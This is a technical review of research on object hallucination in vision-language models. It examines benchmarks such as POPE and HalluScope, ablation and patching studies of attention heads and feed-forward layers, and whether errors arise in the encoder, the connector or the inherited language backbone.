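Nothing in a baseball scene looks like a statue, but a batting helmet looks a lot like a baseball cap. A model that correctly answers that there is no statue may therefore be unable to detect that there is no cap, though the argument about associations assumes it can. Good results on random objects show only that the encoder can handle easy cases, not that it can tell apart things that usually appear in the same places.

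The construction of HalluScope illustrates the difficulty, because even systems built to locate objects made the same kind of plausible mistake. In the baseball picture, Florence-2 initially reported a baseball cap, which a later check removed. In another picture, a second detector, Grounding DINO, gave "handbag" a confidence of 0.598 when the object was a shopping bag, just below the 0.6 threshold for accepting an object without further checks. Khayatan and colleagues attribute the handbag error to how close the two objects are in meaning.

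The labels could also be wrong. When Grounding DINO was unsure, Qwen2-VL-7B labelled the object as present or absent, based on the relevant part of the image and its own description of the whole image. Qwen2-VL-7B also has the highest score in the table on plausible absent objects. Some of that lead may come from its answers being scored against labels it helped produce.

The method of choosing plausible objects makes such mistakes more damaging. It takes the highest-ranked object labelled absent, so it tends to pick objects that fit the scene and are present but that the detectors missed. Neuhaus and Hein found the same weakness in POPE's adversarial questions. Checking a sample of HalluScope's absent objects by hand would help show how much of the fall from 91% to 55% comes from labelling errors.

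Even if the labels were perfect and the objects easy to tell apart, the models could have learned these associations from photographs, which are also the source of the PMI values. One test would be to give the original text-only backbone a list of the objects in each scene and ask whether the plausible object is likely to be there too. If its answers were better than visual resemblance at predicting which absent objects the multimodal model reports as present, there would be a much stronger case that the model inherited these associations from its backbone.

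### What a false presupposition adds

The evidence on wording is better because the picture and the object stay the same while the question changes. LLaVA-1.5 denied that the plausible object was present in 54.6% of the images when asked directly, but in 93.7% it failed to reject a question that assumed the object was there. These shares add up to 148.3%, so the model did both in at least 48.3% of the images. Those answers contradict each other even if the image is mislabeled. Poor visual recognition alone cannot explain this, although wording may affect a model's answers more when its recognition is uncertain.

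The two kinds of question differ in more than the presupposition. The questions about presence tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", while those with a false presupposition are open. To answer an open question correctly, the model has to say without being asked that the question is mistaken, and its training may never have encouraged this. GPT-5-mini then judges the reply from its text and the name of the object, and counts the object as absent if the reply does not mention it. A one-word answer such as "red" could therefore count as a rejection, so the true rejection rates may be lower than those in the table.

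This looks more like an inherited habit of answering questions than an inherited association between objects. The model can name a logo without associating baseball with caps, because the question already mentions the cap. HalluScope could distinguish the two explanations by adding questions that falsely presuppose random objects, such as asking what the statue is made of when the image has no statue. If models accepted these presuppositions as readily as those about objects that fit the scene, their associations would matter little here. If they rejected most of them, the errors would depend on both the scene and the question.

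Khayatan and colleagues rank wording above learned associations as a cause because wording lowers the scores more. That ranking holds for their questions but isn't evidence about captions, where the prompt usually names no object. They also say accuracy on present and random objects stays above 85% throughout, but Molmo rejected only 76.5% of the random objects in the Florence-2 set. For Molmo, visual errors or a tendency to say "yes" account for more of the problem.

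### When the encoder has information that the model does not use

A stronger test of the encoder is to read the answer directly from its output and compare it with the whole model's answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this for six tasks that depend on vision, including judging depth and finding matching points in two pictures. The models performed far worse than the readouts from their own encoders, and often scored close to chance.

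*Hidden in plain sight* considers three explanations. Visual information did not seem to disappear on its way through the model, since readouts at every layer were about as accurate as those from the encoder. Misunderstood instructions seemed to be at most a small part of the problem, since training a few extra input vectors to serve as a better prompt helped only a little. The remaining explanation was how the backbone uses the information, and further training of the backbone helped more than training the encoder or connector. The models' choices among the options also resembled those they made without an image, which Fu and colleagues take as a sign of inherited language priors.

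This is better evidence than the CLIP check in *NoLan* that the backbone can fail to use good visual information, but it is less clear that language priors are the reason. In a multiple-choice test, a model may favour the letter A, which is unrelated to expecting knives in kitchens. The readout's task is also easier, because the researchers have already chosen which parts of the pictures to compare, while the model has to work that out from the question.

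Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose a different reason for the gap: models match things by name and struggle when there is no name to use. They asked models to find the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another, with four options. Some points had an obvious name, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet. In a second task, the models matched either common shapes, such as stars, or invented squiggles. For the readout, the researchers compared the internal vectors for the marked area with those for the four options and chose the most similar. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

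| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Internal readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |

The readout's score is slightly inflated because it uses whichever layer worked best. The model's best answers still nearly matched it for named points, but fell 29 percentage points short for invented shapes. Written reasoning made the results for invented shapes worse, and Shahgir and colleagues found that the models described these shapes with details that were not there. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but for the smallest version of InternVL3.5 the gap was larger for named points than for invented shapes.

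In this account, the error comes from the backbone. The model loses visual detail because it has no words for it, then fills in the missing detail when it has to write something. Text doesn't make a particular wrong answer likely here, since no text describes a squiggle invented for the test. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the shapes improved their matching, which supports this explanation.

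A backbone can also make up for poor visual information. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) examined three models with CLIP encoders and found that when the visual vectors carried less context from the rest of the image, the backbone could largely compensate. Knowledge of which objects usually appear together could both help a model identify a half-hidden fork and lead it to report a knife that is not there.

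### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on familiar images altered to contradict a strong expectation. Birds have a third leg, dogs have a fifth, the Adidas logo has an extra stripe, and flags, chessboards and other game boards are changed. Unlike the questions in POPE or HalluScope, those asked here, such as how many legs the animal has, do not suggest a wrong answer, so the expectation has to come from the picture or the model.

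The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar ones. Accuracy was 2.12% on questions about animals' legs and 51%, about the same as guessing, on yes-or-no questions about optical illusions. Without the illusion questions, the average falls to 11.4%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar mistakes, but the study does not cover models from 2026.

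These errors show more clearly than POPE that a model can repeat what is usually true when the picture shows otherwise. When asked directly whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or an equivalent question about other subjects, the models answered correctly only 25% of the time. Most of these errors are not object hallucinations, though, since a model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog has missed a leg rather than invented an object.

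Poor vision explains some of the failures. Accuracy was 0.4% for logos on cars and 17.6% for logos on shoes, and Vo and colleagues suggest accuracy was lower for cars because their logos were much smaller. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes were hard to spot.

The encoders do seem to capture the extra legs, since a simple classifier trained on encoder output counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. The classifier presumably used encoders from open models, because those of the five commercial models are not public. It was also trained specifically to count legs, so its accuracy shows that the encoder output contained the information, but not that a language backbone could easily use it.

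It is harder to say whether the familiar answers come from text. When the researchers wrote the subject's name on the altered image, such as "Adidas" beside a four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 percentage points. They say this confirms that a bias learned from text affects the counting. However, the name might only have made the subject easier to recognise, and the model could have learned from photographs how many stripes to expect.

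Removing the background had a much larger effect, cutting the share of familiar answers by 41 percentage points, to 35%, and raising accuracy by 21 points, to 38%. The background evidently made the models more likely to give the familiar answer. But accuracy rose by only about half as much as the share of familiar answers fell, so many of those answers were replaced by other wrong ones. The models were also bad at counting.

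*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports similar behaviour with classic optical illusions. Many models kept the same answer when a change to the picture reversed the correct one. The paper lists language priors as one possible cause, along with tangled visual representations, low resolution, weak connections between image and text, and training that never rewards a model for changing its answer when the picture changes.

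In one test, Vo and colleagues used grids that no model could have read about or seen before. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, but they changed one cell and asked the models what it contained. Average accuracy was still only 22%, and 43% of answers were the number that the surrounding cells would suggest, an expectation that came from the picture itself.

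## Which parts of the language model produce the wrong word, and do they come from text-only training?

Changing the question or the picture shows what affects a model's answer, but not where inside the model the wrong word arises. To find out, researchers have switched off or altered individual parts of the language backbone and checked whether the invented objects disappear from its answers. Several teams have reduced hallucination this way, so some of these parts contribute to it, but the teams identify different parts. The main evidence that the harmful parts come from text-only training is that they behave much as they do in the text model, but this is also true of useful parts.

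### How researchers test the parts

Each layer of a language backbone has two parts. The first, attention, consists of separate **attention heads**, each of which adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The second, the **feed-forward layer**, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total, and the final total determines the next word. Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

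In ablation, researchers switch a part off, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how the probability of a word changes. In activation patching, they run the model once on the real picture and once with the picture hidden by noise, then copy one part's output from the clean run into the noisy one and measure how much of the original answer returns. Researchers can compute contribution scores without altering the model. They convert the running total into word scores just before and just after a part, and treat the difference as that part's contribution.

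### Heads that attend mostly to text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images and used the labels to find the invented objects. They then ablated the attention and feed-forward parts one at a time. The influence of a part c is

I(c) = (1/m) Σₜ [P(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − P₋c(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

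where the sum covers the m words that name invented objects, v is the image, x is the prompt, and P₋c is the probability with part c switched off. If an invented "knife" has a probability of 40% in the full model and 30% without the part, the part scores 0.10 for that word.

On average, the attention parts scored about 3.5 times as high as the feed-forward parts, although they have half as many parameters. This ratio is only for invented objects. Attention might also matter more for real objects, in which case we could learn little from the ratio about hallucination in particular.

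For individual heads, Yang and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each head's influence on real objects from its influence on invented ones. They call the highest-scoring heads hallucination heads. Each head has a small effect, since the scores run from about −0.01 to 0.01. The top 20 are mostly in the middle and later layers, but so are the bottom 20, which influence real objects more than invented ones.

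The two groups differ more in what they attend to. The hallucination heads gave 4.75 times as much attention to text (the prompt and the description so far) as to the image. For the comparison heads, the two amounts differed by a factor of only 1.35.

To test whether this attention causes errors, the team removed a hallucination head's attention to text whenever it exceeded a threshold. They did this for 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 10 in MiniGPT-4, then extended the method to other models:

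| Model | Backbone in multimodal training | CHAIRᵢ, before → after | CHAIRₛ, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | trained | 13.3% → 8.0% | 51.8% → 29.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | trained | 12.4% → 9.4% | 48.6% → 38.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | trained | 6.4% → 5.6% | 23.2% → 20.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | frozen | 13.7% → 11.7% | 40.6% → 35.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | frozen; new layers inserted | 7.4% → 4.9% | 28.4% → 22.6% |
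| Chameleon-30B | no text-only backbone | 12.6% → 12.5% | 38.0% → 34.8% |

The largest reduction, by a factor of about 1.7, was in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In that model, reducing the text attention of random heads helped much less, and increasing the hallucination heads' attention to the image did not help. This is good evidence that these heads' attention to text contributes to invented objects.

Chameleon learned from text and images together from the start, so it has no text-only model to inherit from, and its CHAIRᵢ hardly changed. This result fits the inheritance account but doesn't establish it, because the models differ in too many other ways. LLaVA-1.6-34B's score also fell only slightly, even though it was built on a text-only model. Larger LLaVA models also had fewer influential heads, with 42 in the 7-billion-parameter version, 37 in the 13-billion one and 10 in the 34-billion one. Yang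 and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of size from those of the backbone and the training data.

### Attention to text is not always harmful

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, also ablated heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found a similar pattern. The 20 heads that most influenced invented words gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the least influential heads.

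They also tested the method of Yang and colleagues on the same model. It again reduced hallucination, lowering CHAIRₛ from 51.8% to 35.2%, but the score on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, fell from 27.6 to 23.5. Yang and colleagues had reported a rise on MM-Vet from 31.4 to 34.3. The largest loss in the later test was on questions that need knowledge, where the score fell from 14.5 to 8.2. If that result holds, the same heads also help the model recall facts, and switching off their attention to text impairs that recall.

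Models can also draw on earlier text when they correctly name objects in an image. *AdaIAT* (2026) compared a model's attention when it named real and invented objects. The model attended more to the image when naming real objects, as the usual account predicts, but it also attended more to the text it had already written. Too much attention to text therefore cannot fully explain hallucination.

The amount of attention is also a poor guide to its effect. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so less attention to text means a larger share for the image even if the image contributes nothing more to the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, therefore split each head's output into a part from image positions and a part from text positions. They estimate the effect of the text part as

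Δ_text = ℓ(both parts on) − ℓ(text part off),

where ℓ is the log-probability of the word the model is about to write, and do the same for the image part. In some heads the image part lowers the word's score while the text part raises it. These are the best candidates for an expectation that overrides the picture, and the method suppresses their text part most strongly.

Even this split does not isolate language priors, because by the middle layers, earlier heads have added image information to the vectors at text positions. A head that attends to the word "fork" in the description so far may also pick up information the model drew from the image when generating that word.

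### Does similarity to the text model show that the error is inherited?

Yang and colleagues argue that the hallucination heads inherited their attention to text from the original language model, Vicuna. They gave Vicuna the same prompt and description as the multimodal model, with a placeholder instead of the image, and compared each head's attention within the description in the two models. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the patterns match exactly, was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top comparison head. Sun and colleagues found averages of 0.81 for the most influential heads and 0.69 for the least influential.

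The team also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage that trains the backbone on image data. The attention patterns of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than those of the top three comparison heads. This suggests that the tuning left some of the hallucination heads close to their original state.

In MiniGPT-4, the similarity to its backbone, Llama 2, was 0.93 for the top hallucination head and 0.59 for the top comparison head. The backbone is frozen, so both heads have the same weights as in the text model. The lower figure therefore means that the comparison head's attention changes more when there is a real picture to attend to, not that MiniGPT-4 inherited the head to a lesser degree.

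The measure therefore shows how little a head depends on the image, rather than where the head came from. A head that attends almost entirely to text will behave much as it did in the text model, whether or not it causes errors. Yang and colleagues found heads that attend heavily to text without contributing to hallucination, such as head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They suggest that these heads keep sentences fluent.

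Helpful heads also carry over from the text-only model. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish answers that fit the given text or image from those that do not, and scored each head by its classifier's accuracy. Within the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families, the scores of text-only models and their multimodal descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98. When the team used different data for the two kinds of model, the correlations between Vicuna and the LLaVA models were still 0.51 to 0.64, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and Mistral, an unrelated language model.

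Training changed LLaVA's backbone so little that nearly everything in its attention heads, good and bad, is inherited from Vicuna. On the measure Choi and colleagues used, the attention-head weights of Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants differed by about 0.03 on average, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

The team then amplified the heads of LLaVA-1.5 that had scored well in text-only Vicuna. For descriptions of up to 64 tokens, this lowered CHAIRₛ from 23.0% to 17.4%, while using scores from LLaVA-1.5 itself lowered it only to 21.6%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, using scores from Qwen2.5 in the same way raised CHAIRᵢ from 5.3% to 5.9%. The LLaVA result still shows that text-only training can produce heads that help a model describe a picture faithfully.

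To test directly whether the heads inherited their preference for the wrong word from text-only training, researchers could compare the heads' effects on words rather than their attention patterns. They could give Vicuna the description up to the invented "knife", switch off the same heads, and check whether "knife" becomes less likely there too. If it did, the heads would already have favoured the wrong word before the model had any access to images. Otherwise, the multimodal model would be using inherited heads to produce an error that started elsewhere.

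Text-only models also have neurons in their feed-forward layers whose activity predicts false answers, and in *H-Neurons* (2025), fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to do this. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether these neurons work across six subjects, including law, finance and science. The detector's AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but only 0.563 in a different one. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, and guessing gives 0.5. If false facts about law and science involve different neurons, there is little reason to expect a single inherited set to cause invented objects in pictures.

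### Feed-forward layers that push towards the wrong answer

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *FADE*. They argue that attention gathers evidence from the image, and that feed-forward layers 16 to 22 of LLaVA-1.5-7B add language priors that can override that evidence.

They used contribution scores on 50 of POPE's adversarial questions to measure how much each part raised the score of the correct answer, then subtracted how much it raised the score of the wrong one. A positive result means the part pushed the model towards the correct answer.

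| Part | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All attention parts | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| All feed-forward layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |
| Feed-forward layer 18 alone | +6.0 | −2.4 |

Ten wrong answers are a very small sample, and most of them may not be hallucinations. The POPE scores that Guo and colleagues report for the unaltered model imply that about 70% of its errors on adversarial COCO questions were omissions, where it denied that a present object was there. If the sample was typical, the model affirmed an absent object in only about three of the ten.

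When the model gives a wrong answer, some of its parts will usually have made negative contributions, meaning that they pushed towards that answer, because the contributions of all the parts add up to the change in the correct answer's lead between the first layer and the last. The more informative result is that this push came in feed-forward layers. But those layers pushed even harder towards the correct answer when the model was right, which suggests that they turn whatever evidence reaches them into an answer. The scores do not show that this evidence came from text.

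Weakening these layers had only small effects, which suggests that they are not the main source of hallucination. When Guo and colleagues reduced the output of layer 18 by 60%, LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the adversarial COCO questions rose from 84.2% to 84.6%. For descriptions, they removed the output of layer 20, which lowered CHAIRₛ from 49.8% to 46.6%. On InternVL3-8B, their method raised CHAIRₛ from 29.2% to 31.0%.

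InstructBLIP is an exception: its CHAIRᵢ fell from 38.5% to 14.0%. But Sun and colleagues measured only 20.2% for InstructBLIP without intervention, so part of the drop may reflect an unusually high starting point.

### Parts that carry both right and wrong answers

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, ran activation patching on five newer models, with 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for each. For each attention or feed-forward part, they calculated

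effect = (lead of the correct answer after restoring the part) − (lead in the noisy run).

They then took questions about absent objects and compared each part's effect on the ones the model had answered correctly with its effect on the ones it had answered wrongly. They call the parts with a larger effect on correct answers the grounding pathway, and those with a larger effect on wrong answers the hallucination pathway. Each model had between 26 and 48 such parts.

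Of the 15 strongest hallucination parts in the study, three from each model, eight are feed-forward layers and seven are attention parts, so neither type stands out as the cause. Of the 15 strongest grounding parts, 13 are feed-forward layers. In LLaVA-1.6, the top three are feed-forward layers 17, 18 and 20, which fall within the range that Guo and colleagues hold responsible for language priors in LLaVA-1.5. The two models have different backbones, so the layer numbers may match by chance.

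Liu and colleagues next weakened the hallucination parts and tested each model on 400 other questions. The rates of wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy changed little. We used these published figures to calculate how often the models denied objects that were present, assuming that half the questions named such objects.

| Model | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | Accuracy |
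|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 12% → 26% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 8% → 22% | 88.4% → 86.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 9% → 15% | 88.0% → 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 15% → 22% | 88.2% → 87.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 18% → 20% | 88.5% → 88.5% |

In every model, an increase in missed objects cancelled out the gain. Llama 3.2's 76% reduction came with more than twice as many missed objects. The hallucination pathway may therefore consist largely of parts that favour the answer "yes", whether or not the object is there.

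Two results suggest that weakening selected parts of the language model does more than shift its answers towards "no". Weakening the same number of random parts instead raised the rate of wrong "yes" answers by an average of 3 percentage points across the three models tested. The effect also varied by question type on AMBER, where the correct answer to every question used was "no". Three models made 36% to 47% fewer errors about relations between objects, but only two improved much on attributes such as colour. A uniform shift towards "no" should have reduced both kinds of error.

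Restoring the grounding parts normally raised the correct answer's lead, but when the models hallucinated, it lowered the lead in all five. The parts were passing on information from the real picture, and this made the wrong "yes" more likely than noise did. Liu and colleagues think a language bias had changed what the parts carried, but an encoder that mistook a helmet for a cap would have the same effect.

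They also argue that the two pathways develop during multimodal training instead of coming from a particular backbone. The layout was roughly similar across the models, with hallucination parts mostly in the early layers and at either end of the network, and grounding parts in the middle and later layers. The exact layers differed, even between the two InternVL3 models.

The differences in detail between the five models are weak evidence against inheritance, because no two models share a backbone, and parts inherited from different text models would differ in the same way. The claim of a shared layout also relies on tests that found no significant difference between models, which does not show that they are alike. The study did not examine the text-only backbones.

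Llama 3.2 is especially hard to reconcile with this view. Its language model stayed frozen during multimodal training, and only eight of its 40 layers are new. Those eight layers contain 16 parts, but the hallucination pathway has 20, so at least four belong to the original text model. Multimodal training cannot have changed their weights, though it may have changed the information that reaches them.

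### Why the studies point to different parts

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Suppose an attention head reads the word "fork" in a description, and a later feed-forward layer uses that information to raise the score for "knife". Ablating the head lowers the probability of "knife", so the head appears responsible. A contribution score points to the feed-forward layer instead, because the score for "knife" rises there. Yang et al. and Guo et al. could therefore be describing the same process.

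Activation patching can find only parts of the model that respond to the image. If a part produces the same output with the real picture as with noise, copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing. The study by Liu and colleagues would therefore miss a pure language prior, such as a part that always favours "knife" after "fork" regardless of the picture.

The size of the parts tested also matters. Yang and colleagues tested individual heads, while the other two studies treated all the heads in a layer as one part. A layer can contain one head that promotes invented objects and another that promotes real ones, and their effects may cancel out when measured together.

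The tasks differ too. In a long description, the model has already written many words, and a head that attends to text can pick up associations from them. In POPE, the model answers after a single question that names the object, and the word under study is "yes" or "no" rather than an object name such as "knife". Parts that favour "yes" could therefore strongly affect POPE answers while hardly affecting descriptions.

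Other tasks seem to involve other heads. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked for heads behind counting errors that the prompt provokes. In all three models studied, the most influential head was in the first layer, whereas Yang and colleagues found theirs in the middle and later layers.

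## How much hallucination starts in the encoder or the connector?

The studies of heads and layers looked for the source of the wrong word inside the language backbone, but the backbone's only information about the image comes from the vectors it receives. If the encoder or the connector fails to distinguish a batting helmet from a baseball cap, the parts of the backbone that favour the word "cap" are responding correctly to inaccurate vectors.

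Researchers have tested this explanation by replacing the picture with words, testing the encoder alone, damaging or upgrading it, and searching the image vectors for objects that are not in the picture. Their results make it likely that the encoder causes some hallucination. But in the two studies that estimate how often the visual information is missing, it was present for most wrong answers.

### Replacing the picture with words

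Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested each component of LLaVA-1.5 separately. Their first test bypassed the encoder and the connector by giving the language model a written list of the objects that COCO's annotators had labelled in a picture, followed by a POPE question. If the language model hallucinates objects because of what it learned from text, it should still hallucinate some of them when given the list.

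They ran the test on Vicuna before multimodal training and on the version inside LLaVA. The table shows results for POPE's adversarial questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming that half the questions name objects that are present.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | picture | 85.1% | 7% | 23% |
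| Vicuna-7B, before multimodal training | list | 93.0% | 0% | 14% |
| Vicuna-7B, from LLaVA | list | 99.7% | under 1% | under 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | picture | 84.3% | 27% | 4% |
| Vicuna-13B, before multimodal training | list | 90.0% | 20% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B, from LLaVA | list | 99.3% | at most 1.3% | at most 1.3% |

Across all three versions of POPE, LLaVA's language model scored between 99.3% and 100% when given the list. Jing and colleagues conclude that hallucination comes mainly from the encoder or the connector. The strongest evidence comes from the larger LLaVA, which answered yes for 27% of the absent objects when given the picture and for almost none when given the list.

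However, reading a list of objects is much easier than interpreting a picture. To tell whether there is a knife, the model only has to check whether the list includes the word "knife". An image vector may contain faint or ambiguous signs of a knife, in a form that was absent from the language model's training text. The model's expectations should matter most when the evidence is weak, which it never is in this test. The backbone could therefore pass the test and still cause the errors on pictures. A harder version would give it uncertain descriptions, such as "a long shiny object beside the fork", and count how often it answers that there is a knife.

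The comparison also favours the list because the list and the correct answers come from the same labels, so wrong labels lower only the score of the model that sees the picture. Neuhaus and Hein count about 5.5% of POPE's labels as wrong, so even a model with perfect vision would score about 94% or 95%.

The scores of the original Vicuna models are more surprising. The 7-billion-parameter model's only errors were denials of objects on the list. The 13-billion-parameter model never denied a listed object, but it affirmed 20% of the absent objects in the adversarial questions and 10% in the popular ones. It had learned only from text and had a correct list to read, yet it made more errors about objects that fit the scene. This looks like inherited content, which the test seems to rule out. The model could also have read the list loosely, for instance by counting a listed truck as a car. The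 random questions would help to show whether it simply tended to say "yes", but their published accuracy and F1 are identical to those for a different set of questions, which suggests a copying error. Whatever the cause, the version from LLaVA made almost none of these mistakes.

Replacing the picture with words helped less with attributes and relations. Jing and colleagues used Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with detailed annotations, to write yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog is red or whether it is standing on a table. When LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter language model received the annotations in words, it answered 68% of the attribute questions correctly, compared with 65% from the picture. On relations, its accuracy was lower with words (63%) than with the picture (68%). The encoder and connector cannot have caused the errors it made with words. The larger model gained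 far more from words, with accuracy rising from 56% to 75% on attributes and from 56% to 84% on relations.

### What CLIP gets wrong by itself

Next, Jing and colleagues tested CLIP, LLaVA's encoder, on its own. For each picture they wrote one true and one false sentence of the form "There is a chair in the image" and checked which one CLIP rated as more similar to the picture. Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 83.3% of the time for random objects, 87.3% for popular ones and 86.0% for adversarial ones, but only about 62% of the time for attributes and about 60% for relations.

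Making CLIP choose between two sentences avoids the main weakness of the CLIP check in *NoLan*, where the result depended on an unstated threshold. CLIP evidently makes many mistakes in this test, but the vectors that LLaVA uses may not contain the same mistakes. To compare a picture with a sentence, CLIP condenses the whole picture into one vector and compares it with a vector from its own text encoder. LLaVA does not use the text encoder, and it takes a separate vector for each small patch of the picture. A fork in the corner may be easy to detect in a few patch vectors but almost undetectable in the single vector for the whole picture.

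LLaVA's results suggest that this happens. The 13-billion-parameter version answered 91.3% of the random questions correctly, eight points more than CLIP, although CLIP only had to choose between two sentences, which should be easier than judging one object alone. Jing and colleagues credit LLaVA's training, which uses varied questions about image details. The language model may also fill gaps from context, as *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* found it did when the visual vectors carried less context.

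Two other studies disagree about how much CLIP contributes to hallucination. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) found that CLIP could not reliably reject captions that mention absent objects, and that LLaVA hallucinated less when its CLIP encoder was replaced with an improved version. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) re-examined the evidence from CLIP's similarity scores and concluded that the encoder's limits alone are not necessarily the cause. The LLaVA result is more informative than CLIP's error rate because it measures the whole model after a change to the encoder. When Jing and colleagues made a similar change, LLaVA's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on POPE and by three points on attributes.

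### What the connector keeps and what it changes

A connector can fail by discarding information or by passing it on in a form that the backbone cannot use. To test for the first problem, Jing and colleagues compared how well a simple classifier could name the object in a picture from the vectors before and after LLaVA's connector. They define the usable information about a label Y in vectors Φ as

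I(Φ → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label at the start and H(Y | Φ) is what remains once the best classifier of a chosen kind has used the vectors. If the connector loses nothing, I is the same on both sides.

They estimated the difference from the classifier's accuracy, using the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10, from 81.8% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.0% to 70.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop was the largest, a relative loss of 1.6%.

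These collections mostly show one main object per picture, whereas hallucination usually concerns small or half-hidden objects in a crowded scene. A connector could preserve the main object but lose smaller ones, such as a fork. The result also applies only to connectors like LLaVA's, which converts each patch vector separately into a longer one. BLIP-2's Q-Former condenses the encoder's output, so it could discard far more.

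Jing and colleagues tested for the second problem by comparing the connector's output for a picture with the word vectors of its caption. The cosine similarity, where 0 would mean no relation, was between 0.03 and 0.06 in three sets of captions. They suggest that this misalignment could be one cause of hallucination.

A low cosine similarity between the connector's output vectors and word embeddings is weak evidence that misalignment causes hallucination. Training rewards the connector for making the right caption likely, whether or not its vectors resemble word embeddings, and the language model's first layers may translate those vectors into a form the later layers can use. LLaVA also describes most objects correctly with the same connector, so misalignment would explain its errors only if the cosine were lower for the images it gets wrong.

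Jing and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by training the connector to bring each picture's vectors closer to its caption's. Their best version raised accuracy from 87.4% to 88.6% on POPE's random questions but lowered it from 85.1% to 84.6% on the adversarial ones. They concluded that object hallucination may not be directly related to alignment. Alignment did help with questions that require knowledge of people and places, where accuracy on entities rose from 78% to 84%. This may be because the backbone needs a recognisable name to recall a fact.

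*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) makes a more specific argument for the connector as a source of failures. It argues that because vision and language models learn from different data, their representations cannot be fully aligned, even in larger models. A multimodal model can therefore fail to recognise something that its encoder and backbone each represent, if the paired training data never included it. This should matter most for models with frozen parts, which depend on the connector to link the encoder and backbone. But the argument is unlikely to explain errors on POPE, because the 80 COCO object types are common in LLaVA's training data. It also predicts that a model will fail to recognise an object, which is different from reporting one that is absent.

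### Damaging and upgrading the encoder

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Priors* that research has overstated the role of text. They expect errors in vision to matter more for POPE's one-word answers than for long descriptions.

They first compared 500 pictures for which LLaVA-1.5 had answered all ten questions correctly with 500 for which it had made at least one mistake. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of a picture and its human caption was 0.158 in the first group and −0.122 in the second. Unlike those of Jing and colleagues, these averages are split by whether the model answered correctly. But crowded or unusual pictures are harder both to match with a short caption and to answer questions about, so the low similarity may not have caused the mistakes.

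They also mapped which areas of the picture most affected the answer. When the object was present but the model answered wrongly, the influence was more spread out than in correct answers (5.1% higher entropy, a measure of spread). When the model reported an object that was absent, the influence was more concentrated (6.2% lower entropy). The second pattern would fit a model mistaking something specific, such as a helmet, for the object. But the maps trace the answer back through the whole model, so they do not show whether the mistake arose in the encoder or the backbone.

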